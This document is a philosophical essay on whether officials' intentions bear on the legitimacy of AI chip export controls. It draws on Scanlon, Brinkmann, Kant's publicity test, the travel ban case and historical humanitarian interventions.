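In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon tries to explain why intentions seem to affect whether an act is permissible, even if they don't. He distinguishes using moral principles to find the reasons for and against an act when deciding what to do from using them to judge whether someone weighed those reasons properly.

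Suppose a man breaks a promise because breaking it is profitable. His act is wrong because he promised, though his friends can also truly say that he was wrong to treat profit as a good enough reason. If he had asked them beforehand whether he could break the promise, they would have reminded him that he had made it, and it would have been strange to warn him that he would be aiming at profit. Scanlon thinks that intentionalists mistake a flaw in someone's reasoning for the reason the act is wrong.

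Scanlon imagines a bombing raid that would destroy a munitions plant and also kill enough civilians to demoralise the enemy public. He holds that the raid is permissible only if destroying the plant is enough to justify it. The demoralisation may help to win the war, but it adds nothing to the justification. By the same reasoning, a control that reduces danger and also enriches the state's companies has to be justified as a safety measure alone. The state may keep the profits, but it can't use them to justify the burden on a Malaysian operator.

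That step also assumes that one country's commercial gain can't justify a burden on people in other countries. Governments do count such gains when they set tariffs, but a tariff governs access to the state's own market. The November 2026 rule restricts what a Malaysian operator may sell to a Chinese company, and it is hard to see why the operator should accept American profits as a reason for that restriction.

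Scanlon says that showing that intentions never make an act wrong would take a more general argument than the one he gives, and he is unsure whether one could succeed. Markoč concludes that the best evidence for anti-intentionalism is that nobody has given a good account of why an intention should make an act wrong. This is a respectable but not decisive case about individual conduct.

### Why the case may be stronger for policies

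Brinkmann (2017), in *Political Anti-Intentionalism*, argues that someone could think intentions matter when a person acts and still deny that they matter to a government's policies. He asks about legitimacy rather than permissibility. He divides a political decision into five features: the agent who makes it, the procedure the agent follows, the decision's content, its foreseeable outcomes, and the agent's intention.

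For the November rule, the agents are BIS and the two bodies behind the text, the procedure allowed comments only afterwards, the content is the licence requirement, and the outcomes include the delays at Moonshot and any reduction in danger. Political theorists have written a great deal about these four features and very little about intention. Brinkmann argues that intention does not independently affect whether a decision is legitimate.

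Brinkmann begins with a gangster who buys a coffee. The gangster would maim or kill Smith, who serves him, for slight enjoyment, but today he queues, pays and leaves like everyone else. Brinkmann thinks the gangster is vile but that his buying the coffee is permissible.

The political counterpart is a party of religious fanatics who win a free election and reform the welfare system. By the best liberal theory of justice, the reform is a great improvement. The fanatics follow the constitution, listen to everyone with an open mind and offer reasons that all citizens could accept, but their own purpose is to bring about the Kingdom of God, and they believe atheists are doomed. Brinkmann considers the reform fully legitimate, though he agrees that the fanatics should not have had that purpose. He also stipulates that keeping the old system would not have been a disaster, so the example avoids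 the flaw that Liao found in cases like Alfred's.

Some people will still feel uneasy about the fanatics. Brinkmann replies that the unease may have other sources, because an intention can matter *derivatively*, through something else such as a threat or a risk, without mattering *fundamentally*. In his example, Publicus is just like the gangster except that he tells Smith what he thinks of him. Smith can reasonably take this as a threat, and it is wrong to order coffee in a threatening way. If Publicus then sends a robot that Smith knows can only queue, order, wait and pay, the announcement was still wrong, but it is hard to see anything wrong with sending the robot. Likewise, if secular officials faithfully carry out the fanatics' reform and would block any slide into theocracy, Brinkmann finds it harder to believe that the fanatics' purpose makes the reform illegitimate.

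He doesn't expect these stories to settle the matter. Most people have fairly firm reactions to cases about killing, but their views on legitimacy depend on what they already believe about elections, law and good government. He therefore puts more weight on two general arguments.

One argument for this view is that a right lets its holder decide badly as well as wisely. The owner of a pen may use it wastefully, and people may think less of her, but she doesn't lose her right to it. An army commander can lose the right to command by ordering war crimes, but not, it seems, by having contempt for his soldiers. If legitimacy is a right to rule, governments should not generally lose it through bad intentions either.

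The other argument is about coordination. Two people who disagree about whether eating meat is permissible can each act on their own view, but they can't each have their own tax system, so they need roughly the same idea of which decisions bind them both. Legitimacy helps people live together under decisions that some of them think are mistaken. It couldn't do so if everyone first had to agree on what ministers secretly wanted, which is hard to discover and easy for ministers to misrepresent. Brinkmann concludes that legitimacy should depend on features of a decision that people can identify from the outside.

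Blum and Goldberg's discussion of self-defence law suggests a doubt about this last step. They imagine a tennis player, Roger, who finds his hated rival Rafa attacking a stranger and takes the chance to cripple him, which also saves the stranger. The law does not clearly settle whether Roger could plead defence of another. Even if it did excuse him, Blum and Goldberg warn against concluding that he acted well, because lawmakers may leave out a morally important fact when they doubt that a jury could establish it. Perhaps people should ignore officials' intentions for the same practical reason, even though the intentions matter. Brinkmann partly answers this doubt. If the only point of calling decisions legitimate is to let people coordinate, a fact that nobody can reliably establish is unlikely to be what makes them legitimate.

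Both arguments are weaker when a state rules over foreigners. The argument from rights shows that bad intentions wouldn't take away the United States' right to decide for the Malaysian operator, but it doesn't show that the United States had that right to begin with. He can't vote in American elections. Brinkmann mostly has fellow citizens in mind, who share procedures for settling their disagreements. Washington and Beijing have no shared procedure for deciding who may rent chips in Malaysia. They are even less likely to agree on each other's motives, so a test based on external features still looks better than one based on intentions. But because the agent and the procedure provide so little support, the justification has to rest almost entirely on the control's content and outcomes.

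### Neutral reasons for a control

Many liberal philosophers think that a state should justify its laws with reasons that everyone subject to them could reasonably accept. Brinkmann finds this demand ambiguous. It could mean that the government has to *offer* such reasons in public, that such reasons have to *exist*, or that the government has to *act on* them. The fanatics in his example offer acceptable reasons for their reform, and such reasons exist, but they act on theological reasons.

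Someone could make the same demand of an AI control. People in Kuala Lumpur and Beijing could accept preventing an engineered pandemic as a reason for the control, but not keeping American companies ahead. It then matters a great deal whether the acceptable reason only has to exist or officials must also act on it.

Brinkmann suspects that the answer depends on the purpose of the demand. If the purpose is to respect people by not coercing them in ways they couldn't accept, the state's treatment of them is what counts, and it is enough that a good reason exists. If the purpose is to form a community whose members can rely on each other's concern, their actual reasons count as well. The first purpose fits export controls better, because the Malaysian operator can demand not to be coerced without good reason, but he and the US Commerce Department are hardly members of a community of mutual concern.

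### Two states with the same rule

Imagine two states, Alder and Birch, that each design leading AI chips. Both require a licence for any foreign data centre that wants to sell large amounts of computing power to companies from a rival country. They set the same threshold and conditions for a licence. In each state an independent panel hears appeals and reviews the rule every year, and the rule lapses if the panel finds that the danger has passed. The effects are also the same. Both rules make it somewhat less likely that a poorly guarded model will help someone build a pathogen, and both delay the rival's companies by six months.

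Alder's officials are deeply worried about pandemics. Birch's officials know about the pandemic risk but care little about it, and want their country's companies to dominate the market. Both states leave enforcement to civil servants who apply the text as written.

Anti-intentionalists must say that the two rules are either both legitimate or both illegitimate. If the rule is justified in Alder, an operator who needs a licence from Birch has no stronger claim to be free of it. If the rule is too broad, Alder's sincere fear doesn't justify it. People may admire Alder's officials and despise Birch's, and they may owe Birch no gratitude for the safety it provides. But it is hard to name a change to the rule that the operator could ask of Birch but not of Alder.

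An intentionalist can still hold that Birch wrongs him by using him for its own gain, and the example can't refute someone who is sure of that. A more practical objection is that Alder and Birch are too alike to be believable.

Their rules would probably differ in scope, since officials who feared pandemics would look for the companies with the worst safeguards and officials who wanted market share would look for the strongest competitors. Anti-intentionalists can accept this, because if Birch's rule leaves out a careless company that threatens nobody's profits, its content differs from Alder's, and people can criticise that content directly.

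*Enforcement* is more troublesome, because the same text can have very different effects depending on how it is applied. Officials have to decide whether several data centres really operate as one, how long an application may wait and whether an applicant's safeguards are good enough. Ambitious officials could settle every doubtful case in favour of their own industry without changing a word of the rule. Unlike the civil servants in the example, real ones are not like Publicus's robot. BIS issued the November rule and also decides on the licences, so the people who apply the rule are not well insulated from the aims of those who made it.

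The same goes for *later amendment*, because Birch would be slower than Alder to repeal the rule once the rival's companies had good safeguards. One could reply that keeping a rule is a new decision, which people can assess when Birch makes it. But operators decide today whether to build data centres, and they would reasonably prefer to depend on Alder.

Brinkmann can treat all of this as derivative. A biased licensing office is bad because of the decisions it will make, and it would be equally bad if incompetence caused the bias. He compares the gangster with Gregor, who has no ill will but suffers from a violent twitch in coffee houses. It would be wrong for either of them to impose a serious risk of injury on Smith, and we can see that without knowing what Gregor intends. For AI controls, the remedy would be to reduce officials' discretion through published criteria, deadlines, appeals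 and an expiry date. These would protect the operator from careless officials as well as ambitious ones.

Even with these concessions, the view changes what a critic has to prove. Evidence that Birch's officials wanted market share, such as an ambitious speech, would not count against the rule until somebody showed how that wish was likely to affect the rule's terms, enforcement or results. Critics can often show this, but it takes more work than finding evidence of the motive.

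### Discrimination and contempt

Anti-intentionalism is hardest to accept when a government acts out of hostility towards a group. Suppose a legislature requires voters to pass a competence test. The law never mentions race or income, but the legislators chose the test because it would keep minorities and poor people from voting. Their purpose seems to be a large part of what is wrong with the law.

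Brinkmann uses this example himself and accepts that the lawmakers' motives would not be directly relevant in a court that dealt only with legitimacy. Even if they had sincerely wanted better-informed elections, the law could still be illegitimate because it shuts out people who have an equal claim to vote.

Yet he also allows an exception, in which people may judge a policy illegitimate solely because a government made it to keep a minority destitute or powerless. The exception covers intentions that are universally clear and clearly condemnable, because people can coordinate on those as easily as on the text of a law. This is in tension with what he says about the voting test, since the exception would seem to cover the test too if everybody knew that the test's authors wanted to keep a minority powerless.

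The exception would apply to few AI controls. It might cover a government that openly restricted chips to keep another people permanently poor. It does not cover the wish to stay ahead in technology, because many people see nothing wrong with that.

Lillehammer's objection applies to small acts as well as laws. In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Lillehammer (2010) imagines someone who demands to see another person's papers purely because he enjoys the display of power. Asking for papers may be acceptable in principle, but the reason behind this demand seems to be part of what is wrong with it. Scanlon holds that racial discrimination is wrong partly because many people share the same attitudes, so their victims lose access to important goods. Lillehammer notes that this doesn't explain what is wrong with a single insulting act. He also argues that people could reasonably reject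 a moral principle that ignored others' intentions towards them.

Suppose a licensing officer despises Malaysians and enjoys refusing a Malaysian operator's application, which any fair officer would also have had to refuse. The operator has a real grievance and might reasonably want someone else to review his file, but it would be surprising if her contempt entitled him to the licence. An anti-intentionalist can explain the second review as a precaution, since an officer who despises applicants is likely to misread their files. That explanation is weaker if the refusal was plainly correct. Even then, his grievance is about how she treated him, and the rule she applied may be sound.

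### What the state still has to show

This removes only one objection to a control. The state must still answer all the others, and its good intentions don't help it do so. Brinkmann gives the example of a government that raises the minimum wage to help poor people and leaves them worse off. Its good intentions may excuse the ministers, but they don't make the measure legitimate. Likewise, if officials adopted a control out of real fear and it merely pushed Chinese companies towards less careful suppliers, their sincerity would not make it any more legitimate.

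The state would first have to show that the control is necessary. When BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026, it required buyers to screen their remote users. If screening makes some sales to China safe enough, BIS needs to explain why a similar requirement wouldn't be enough for a data centre in Malaysia. One good answer might be that screening catches known criminals but can't reveal what a large company will do with a model after training it.

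Proportionality requires the reduction in danger to be worth the burden on Moonshot's users and the operators who lose business. If Scanlon's reasoning about the raid applies here, American companies' new sales don't count towards the benefit. The test would then be harder to pass than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would include them.

Fairness requires the state to treat similar risks alike. The November rule exempts recipients with American headquarters from the additional licence requirement in Malaysia and four other countries. That could be fair if such companies are less likely to pass chips on, but the state would need evidence that they are. The January condition that sales to China must not delay an American customer's order is harder to defend as a safety measure, because the order in which customers receive chips does little to prevent misuse. The condition would fail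 this test even if everyone at BIS cared only about safety.

Strictly speaking, though, the evidence for a control has to exist but doesn't have to be shared with the people the control affects. If Birch's rule is necessary, proportionate and fair, it is justified even if nobody tells the Malaysian operator why he needs a licence, unless a proper procedure would have required Birch to tell him.

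## The view that publicly given reasons and trust count

Many people would think Birch still owed the Malaysian operator a true explanation. Some positions between intentionalism and anti-intentionalism are meant to account for that thought. On these views, private motives don't settle whether an act is permissible, but the reasons a state gives and displays affect its legitimacy, or at least how far others should trust it.

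To compare these positions, suppose a minister defends a chip rule at an international summit by saying it keeps dangerous models away from people who might use them to start a pandemic. A week later, at a chip factory in her own country, she says the rule keeps the country ahead.

### What an act means to the people it affects

Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, wrote that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked. Dorf (2019), in *Pretexts in the Travel Ban Case, Method-of-Execution Cases, the Assange Indictment*, quotes the remark to show that intentions matter in law. The philosophical difficulty is to explain what difference the intention makes if the harm is the same.

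On Scanlon's account in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), a government that heard the factory speech has learned something about the *meaning* of the minister's act, which is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to act for those reasons. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of the book, Gibbard illustrates the idea with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only to get good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but the man would be foolish to regard him as a protector. Scanlon thinks people respond to this meaning when they blame someone. They conclude that the person's reasons have damaged the relationship, and they change their own attitudes accordingly. The government could likewise treat the minister's next safety warning with more caution, without thinking that her rule was wrong.

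Meaning can also affect permissibility, but only indirectly. Lillehammer explains two ways Scanlon allows this. People might present themselves as having certain reasons, like a man who feigns concern for a rich relative's health to benefit from her will. Or they might let others deal with them on a mistaken assumption about their reasons, as when the relative is generous only because she believes the concern is real. In both cases the basic wrong is misleading someone or exploiting their mistake.

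In his half of Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon gives an example that fits chip controls well. A man tells a close friend that he plans to run for office and what his strategy will be. She secretly plans to run for the same office, and it is wrong of her to let him go on talking. Suppose the minister asks Malaysia for its data centres' customer lists so that her inspectors can look for dangerous users, and Malaysia agrees because of what she said at the summit. If she also wants the lists so that her country's companies can find new customers, she is behaving like the friend.

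The operator's position is different if he applies for a licence only because he would otherwise lose his chips. He has not relied on anything the minister said, and he would have had to comply whatever reason she gave. On Scanlon's account, deception is therefore more clearly wrong where a control depends on voluntary help than where it depends on penalties.

Lillehammer objects that some acts can't be separated from the reasons behind them. He imagines someone who tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition. The story is true and would have come out eventually, but the person tells it just to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks that calling this a humiliation explains what is wrong with it, and that no deeper explanation is needed.

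A licence requirement remains a licence requirement whatever its authors want, so it isn't an act of that kind, but announcing it could be. If the minister announced the rule with jokes about backward foreign engineers, those engineers could object to the announcement even if the rule itself was sound.

Lillehammer also questions one of Scanlon's reasons for keeping intention out of permissibility. Scanlon holds that permissibility concerns only what people can choose, and that they can't choose which considerations strike them as reasons. Lillehammer replies that someone who finds two aims equally reasonable could surely choose between them. Whoever is right, the minister can choose what she says, so she can obey a duty to be truthful about a rule's purpose regardless of what she wants. This gives a theory about public reasons an advantage over one about private intentions.

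### Motives that the people protected could endorse

Just war theory, the body of thought about when and how states may fight, has traditionally required a state to go to war with a right intention. *Intending war rightly* (2016) defends this requirement by treating right intentions as public. It holds that an intention is right when the group it is meant to aid could endorse the motives behind it, so a leader's clear conscience is not enough to meet the requirement.

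A control that prevents an engineered pandemic would help nearly everyone, including most of the people it burdens. Those people could easily endorse the motive the minister gave at the summit.

Whether they could endorse the motive she gave at the factory depends on whether she wants the lead for safety or to dominate other countries. "Keeping ahead" could mean either, so the minister would have to say more before anyone could apply the test.

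The word "could" rightly stops a careless company from defeating a control just by refusing to endorse it, but it also lets the minister decide for herself what foreigners would accept if they were reasonable, and she has an interest in the answer. Consulting them before the rule took effect would be a useful check, even if their refusal didn't bind her.

Conduct can show which motives people are being asked to endorse. *The Gulf War and Just War Theory* examines the stated aims of the coalition governments that fought Iraq in 1991, but also their strategy and the terms on which they were prepared to stop fighting. For a chip rule, the comparable evidence is the terms on which the state would lift it. If the minister meant what she said at the summit, those terms should depend on safeguards.

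### The travel ban and the two speeches

In 2018 the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on entry by nationals of certain countries, most with Muslim majorities. The government defended this "travel ban" on security grounds, but as a candidate Trump had called for a ban on Muslims. The case resembles a disputed AI control in that a state burdened foreigners who had no vote and gave a security reason, while its leader had publicly given a different one.

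Legal theorists, including Micah Schwartzman in *Official Intentions and Political Legitimacy*, used the ban as a test case for whether officials' intentions affect the legitimacy of their acts. *Unconstitutionally Illegitimate Discrimination*, a law review article, argues more generally that a discriminatory motive should be enough to make a government's act unconstitutional, mainly because it damages the government's legitimacy rather than because of stigma or other harm to the victims. This goes further than Brinkmann, who thinks that motives do not affect legitimacy in their own right.

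The argument applies only partly to chip controls. A government that acts out of hostility to a religion denies that the religion's followers count equally, whereas a government that wants to stay ahead in technology may have great respect for its rivals. The factory speech shows ambition, which is a much weaker reason than hostility for calling a rule illegitimate.

The travel ban is more useful for deciding which of the minister's statements count. Take Care's *Motive Matters in Assessing the Travel Ban* argues that statements outside the official announcement can count too, using the example of an imaginary police chief who says on camera that he wants a written test to weed out black applicants. It would be absurd to ignore him because the official notice about the test didn't mention race. By the same reasoning, people abroad may take the minister's factory speech into account, though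 her aides might say that only the official announcement counts because it expresses the government's considered position.

Still, they shouldn't assume it reveals her real reason. Politicians try to please voters as well as diplomats, and a minister who truly fears pandemics might talk to factory workers about the lead because the workers care about their jobs. In the travel ban case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent considered all the evidence together and concluded that "a reasonable observer" would find that hostility to Muslims had mainly driven the policy. Brookings' *The Travel Ban, the Law, and What's Right* cautions that it is hard to tell a primary motive from a secondary one, and that intentions can change.

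The two speeches matter to legitimacy for different reasons. At the summit, the minister gave a justification to the people her rule would bind, so they may hold her to it. Her factory speech is evidence of whether she meant it and of what she left out.

Both statements may be true, since the minister may have mixed motives. If she told the summit that the rule had nothing to do with commerce, her factory speech would show that she lied. If she left commerce out, she misled her audience only if they could reasonably assume safety was her only reason. They probably could, because she was asking them to accept a burden. A patient makes a similar assumption when a doctor recommends a drug, and would feel misled to learn that the manufacturer was paying the doctor.

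American officials have often been more open than this minister. The White House put its warnings about misuse in the same document as its hopes for "American rails", so a foreign reader could object to those hopes but could hardly complain that the government had hidden them.

### Kant's test of publicity

Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace* offers a test for cases in which an official has something to hide. Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the person acting could not make public his maxim, the principle on which he acts. Kant reasons that if a plan has to stay secret because everyone would resist it, it must threaten everyone with injustice.

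One of Kant's examples concerns a ruler who wants to break a promise to another state because his own state's welfare is at stake. The ruler reasons that he gave his word as a sovereign, but that he is also his state's highest official and must put its interests first. Kant replies that if the ruler announced this principle, other states would avoid him or unite against him. The minister may similarly act as a guardian of humanity at the summit while serving her own industry at home. If she told the summit that she would keep her safety promises only while they suited that industry, she could not expect anyone to rely on them.

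In another example, closer to the purpose of some controls, several weaker states wonder whether they may attack a neighbour that has grown alarmingly powerful but has not yet harmed them. Kant says that announcing such a principle would bring on the danger they fear, because the stronger state would strike first. Refusing to sell chips is far milder than war, but a state that does so to weaken a rival before it has done anything wrong is reasoning similarly. Announcing this aim could push the rival to develop its own chips faster.

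Yet the United States has announced its aim repeatedly, and its controls still slow down Chinese developers, so they seem to pass the test, at least for the stated aim. Kant held that failing the test can reveal an injustice, but that passing it doesn't show a policy is just, because a state far stronger than the others has no need to hide its plans. BIS can write openly about maintaining technological superiority partly because so many chip suppliers depend on American technology, while a weaker state might have had to conceal the same aim.

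Kant also gives a positive version of the test, which few controls would pass by accident. He says that a maxim is consistent with both right and politics if it *needs* publicity to succeed. A rule meant to make foreign developers more careful needs publicity, since they can't adopt the safeguards required for a licence unless the state says what those safeguards are. A rule meant only to hold those developers back could work with vague criteria.

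### Whether it is better to admit self-interest

If the minister admits that she wants commercial gain as well as safety, the operator can plan and bargain better. Admitting this also protects her credibility, because if people found out that she had used the fear of a pandemic as cover for sales, they would have less reason to believe her next warning, when the danger might be real.

But admitting to a bad reason doesn't make it a good one. BIS openly put American customers' orders ahead of sales to China, but a Chinese hospital that wanted the chips for medical research would still have no reason to accept being served after an American advertising company.

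Even concealment has an advantage for critics, because a minister who claims to be acting for safety gives them a standard to use against her. They can ask which dangerous abilities the rule keeps from whom, and why screening customers wouldn't work as well. If she says only that her country wants to win, they can still call the rule unjustified, but they can't accuse her of failing by her own standard. She would do best to admit both aims and defend the rule on safety grounds alone. Everyone then knows that her country stands to gain, and has good reason to check the defence carefully.

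### The skilful liar

A theory that gives weight to publicly stated reasons may reward skilled liars. Two ministers might impose identical AI controls, both caring only about market share. One admits this publicly, while the other claims to be worried about pandemics. If legitimacy depended on stated reasons, only the liar's controls would be legitimate.

A single frank remark could also count against an official indefinitely. During the travel ban argument, Chief Justice John Roberts asked the challengers' lawyer whether Trump could ever escape the taint of his earlier statements. Take Care's *Magic Words Thinking in Trump v. Hawaii* recounts Roberts's example of a militarily necessary airstrike that any president would order against a majority-Muslim country. Similarly, a minister who once boasted about market share should still be able to restrict chips in an emergency when any responsible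 official would do so.

One reply to the problem of the liar is that she only seems to have legitimacy. Her lie makes people believe she has a right she lacks, but their belief doesn't give her that right. This reply is coherent, but it makes legitimacy depend on a fact that may never be discovered. As Dorf notes, illicit intentions can be notoriously difficult to prove.

A more practical reply is to hold a minister who lies about her motives to her stated reason. If she says the rule is for safety, others can demand safety-based licence criteria, an expiry date and an independent review. If she accepted these and kept to them for years, she would gain little from lying, because she would be carrying out the policy she had only pretended to want.

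### Whether this is a separate view

The middle position may collapse into one of its rivals, depending on which of these two replies its defenders choose. If the liar's rule is illegitimate because of what she secretly wants, then two rules with the same text, effects and public record can differ in legitimacy solely because of the intentions behind them, which is intentionalism about legitimacy. If only the public record matters, her sincerity is irrelevant. The stated reason is then an outward feature of the decision, like a period for public comment, and an anti-intentionalist can take it into account. Markoč could accept this too, since he denies only that intentions matter *non-derivatively*.

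Meaning has the same ambiguity. Scanlon defines it in terms of the reasons for which the agent acts. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains it as what an act reasonably conveys to others, rather than what the agent inwardly intended. The liar's rule therefore has a bad meaning on Scanlon's definition even though nobody has noticed it, while on Wołk's reading its meaning seems to be good until the lie is exposed.

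The objection largely defeats any attempt to use avowed reasons as a separate test of whether a control is permissible. Scanlon could accept this, since he thinks meaning matters to permissibility only derivatively. Sincerity matters more when a government asks people to take its word. The evidence that a model could help someone build a pathogen may have to stay secret, because publishing it could also help someone build one. The operator then can't check whether the rule is necessary or proportionate, and has to rely on what the minister tells him.

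An anti-intentionalist can say that what he needs is *reliable* information, and that an honest but incompetent minister would serve him just as badly as a dishonest one. That seems right, but it also means that her honesty matters a great deal while he has no other source. The state could make him less dependent on her honesty by letting experts whom both governments trust examine the secret evidence and report whether it supports the rule.

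## Humanitarian intervention and how pure a motive must be

Governments have asked foreigners for this kind of trust before, with far more at stake, when they sent armies across a border and said they were rescuing the people there. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for four centuries about how much self-interest such a rescuer may have. Anyone can compare their answers with actual wars, which isn't possible with stories about bombers and bakers.

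Jeangène Vilmer, in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, defines humanitarian intervention as one or more states using force on foreign soil, without the consent of the state that governs it, to prevent or stop grave and widespread violations of the basic rights of people who are not their citizens. The international relations scholar Chris Brown regrets that the term is defined by the intervention's aim, since this implies that a rescue doesn't count unless the rescuers are "pure at heart".

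A definition of this kind can mislead, because a war that had the wrong aim, and so wasn't *humanitarian*, might still have been justified, for instance as self-defence. Similarly, a chip rule that fails as a safety measure could in principle have some other justification.

The demand for a right aim comes from medieval just war theory. Aquinas required a war to have a legitimate ruler's authority, a just cause and a right intention, meaning an intention to advance good or avoid evil. He was an intentionalist about war, because he held that a wicked intention could make a war unlawful even if it met the other two conditions.

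In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended wars on behalf of another ruler's oppressed subjects, though he knew conquerors would abuse the idea. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (Goodman, 2006) quotes his reply that a right doesn't cease to exist because evil men abuse it, since pirates also sail the sea. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel objected in 1758 that Grotius had supplied ambition "with numberless pretexts".

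### How much self-interest a rescuer may have

The most demanding standard allows no self-interest. Jeangène Vilmer thinks that states don't meet it, can't meet it and shouldn't try. Intervening is expensive and gets people killed, so a government will do it only if it expects some gain, and a government that ignored its own citizens' interests would be failing at its job. Insisting on pure motives could also be terrible for the victims, because ruling out every state with something to gain would make failures to intervene more likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* cites the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which killers murdered nearly a million people in less than three months, as a consequence of not intervening.

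The 2001 report of the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), a panel that Canada set up in 2000, requires only that the *primary* purpose of an intervention be to halt or avert human suffering. The commission called mixed motives "a fact of life" and noted that voters may want some national benefit, such as fewer refugees, before they accept the cost. But a state may not aim to change borders, advance one fighting group's claim to self-determination, occupy territory or overthrow a government, although it may have to disable a regime to protect people. To check states' intentions, the commission preferred them to act in groups and looked for support from the people at risk and from nearby countries.

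Jeangène Vilmer objects that nobody can verify such a ranking of motives. Historians might manage it decades later, once the archives are open, but others have to judge an intervention when it begins, with only the state's word to go on. Suppose someone offers to help you out of trouble, and you discover that he will profit from it. If he admits this but insists that helping you is his main motive, his word is not much evidence.

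Jeangène Vilmer thinks the commission's checks don't help either. The United States listed 48 countries in its coalition for the 2003 Iraq war, which in his view showed only that many governments saw something to gain. Victims can welcome an army that came for selfish reasons, and in a tyranny nobody can reliably ask them. When Saddam Hussein's statue fell in Baghdad, CNN showed joyful Iraqis dancing, while Al Jazeera showed men upset by the American flag over the statue's face. Neighbouring governments also have their own interests. He is a little too dismissive of coalitions, since partners who want different things can refuse to join a plan that serves only one of them. He grants this, but only where the partners are strong enough to resist.

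He would ask instead whether the state's interests conflict with those of the victims, and would accept any amount of self-interest as long as serving it also serves the victims. Nicholas Wheeler had proposed a similar standard in *Saving Strangers* (2000). He argued that an intervention with selfish motives can still count as humanitarian if neither the motives nor the means undermine a good outcome for the people concerned. Wheeler belongs to the "solidarist" school, which holds that states share a duty to uphold human rights everywhere. Herţa (2013), in *Jus in Bello and the Solidarist Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, considers the school's arguments strong in theory but thinks controversial military operations have undermined them in practice.

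Applying the conflict test requires less evidence than ranking a government's motives. An outsider may not be able to tell whether a government cares more about massacres or about the refugees fleeing them, but can still see that ending the massacres would address both concerns.

Bellamy (2004), in *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, returns to the older just war tradition and argues that a state's intentions, as distinct from its motives, are vital. Tesón (2005), in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, relies on the same distinction. In his example, someone pulls a stranger out of danger to look like a hero in the local newspaper. Tesón treats this vanity as a mere motive, which doesn't make the rescue any worse. But the rescuer also planned to get into the newspaper and used the rescue to do it, so one could just as well say that he intended both the rescue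 and the publicity.

Frowe (2014), in *Judging armed humanitarian intervention*, judges an intervention by its justification rather than by the intervener's motives. She holds that intervention is permissible if proportionate force is the only way to avert serious and widespread rights violations, whether under way or threatened, and if the interveners' actions are reasonably likely to help. She objects that judging by motives or intentions puts the intervener's moral character ahead of the interests of the people who need help. She accepts that motives may sometimes matter, but denies that imperfect ones make it wrong for a state to act when it can avert significant suffering.

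### East Pakistan, Cambodia and Iraq

In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing civilians in East Pakistan to crush a movement for self-rule, and millions of people fled to India. India invaded in December and told the UN Security Council that it had "nothing but the purest of motives and the purest of intentions". Heller, in *The Myth of Humanitarian Intervention*, reports that scholars generally think India mainly wanted to protect itself from the influx of refugees, and that it also saw a way to expand its influence. India achieved both aims. The Pakistani army surrendered within two weeks, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. The refugees could go home, and Pakistan, India's chief rival, lost more than half its population.

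Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978. The ruling Khmer Rouge had caused well over a million deaths in less than four years. Vietnam said it was defending itself against repeated attacks across the border. Heller accepts that this was part of the reason but thinks Vietnam also had imperial ambitions in the area. The invasion ended the mass killing and gave Vietnam a safer border and a friendly government in Phnom Penh. But Vietnamese troops stayed for about ten years, and a civil war continued against the remnants of the Khmer Rouge.

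When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, they argued chiefly that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, though they also spoke of freeing the Iraqis. No such weapons were found. The invasion removed a government hostile to the invaders and freed Iraqis from a brutal dictator. Iraqis voted in 2005, but the insurgency and sectarian war that followed the invasion killed more than a hundred thousand civilians.

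Not every author has ruled on all three wars, so some of the verdicts below are inferences from what the standard requires.

| Standard | India, 1971 | Vietnam, 1978–79 | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-interest | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Primarily humanitarian purpose | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |
| No motive that harms the rescue | Passes | Passes for the invasion, doubtful for the occupation | Doubtful |
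| Right intention, whatever the motive | Probably passes | Depends on how one describes the aim | Depends on how one describes the aim |
| Sound justification alone | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |

Whether India's intervention meets the commission's standard depends on whether the test is motive or purpose, and the commission uses both words. If the *motive* has to be primarily humanitarian, a government worried mostly about refugees fails. But the refugees would go home only if the killing stopped, so stopping it could have been India's main *purpose* even if its reasons were self-interested. Under the purpose test, India still has trouble with the ban on advancing a combatant group's claim to self-determination, because it backed the Bengali independence fighters.

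Tesón concludes that the Iraq war was justified as a humanitarian intervention. By his distinction, the coalition could intend to remove a tyrant whatever further goals it had. The test for the baker's intention works here too. Suppose another dictator had taken over, surrendered every weapon and treated Iraqis just as badly. If leaders in Washington would still have called the war a success, they intended to disarm Iraq and merely foresaw that they would liberate it. Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch debated Tesón in the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005). Roth denied that the war was humanitarian and said that defending it as such had given intervention a bad name.

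Critics can condemn the Iraq war without mentioning motives. Goodman cites the legal scholar Tom Farer, who observed that Saddam's abuses were chronic and less severe at the time of the invasion than at various earlier times. Because no massacre was under way, it is hard to show that war was the only way to prevent one.

The other two wars are more of a problem for intentionalists. Aquinas's rule would forbid India's intervention if its wish to weaken Pakistan was wicked, but few people would say the Bengalis should have waited for an army with better motives. McMahan's version, which rules out only wrongful reasons, is more plausible. It would allow India's intervention, because wanting fewer refugees isn't wrongful, while a wish to dominate Cambodia would count against Vietnam. Yet the Khmer Rouge might have kept killing if Vietnam had not invaded, so Liao's warning about high stakes applies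 here.

If stated reasons matter, the two wars must be judged differently, because India pleaded rescue and Vietnam pleaded self-defence. That seems to miss what mattered to the Cambodians. Tesón imagines someone who frees a hostage and then explains, wrongly, that he thought the kidnapper was threatening his own life. The rescue is justified even though he never mentioned the reason that justifies it. Heller points out that a sincerely humanitarian state has an incentive to plead self-defence, because international law doesn't allow wars of rescue without the Security Council's approval. Officials who control chip exports may have a similar incentive. American export law authorises controls for national security and foreign policy, so they have reason to cite those grounds whatever danger worries them most.

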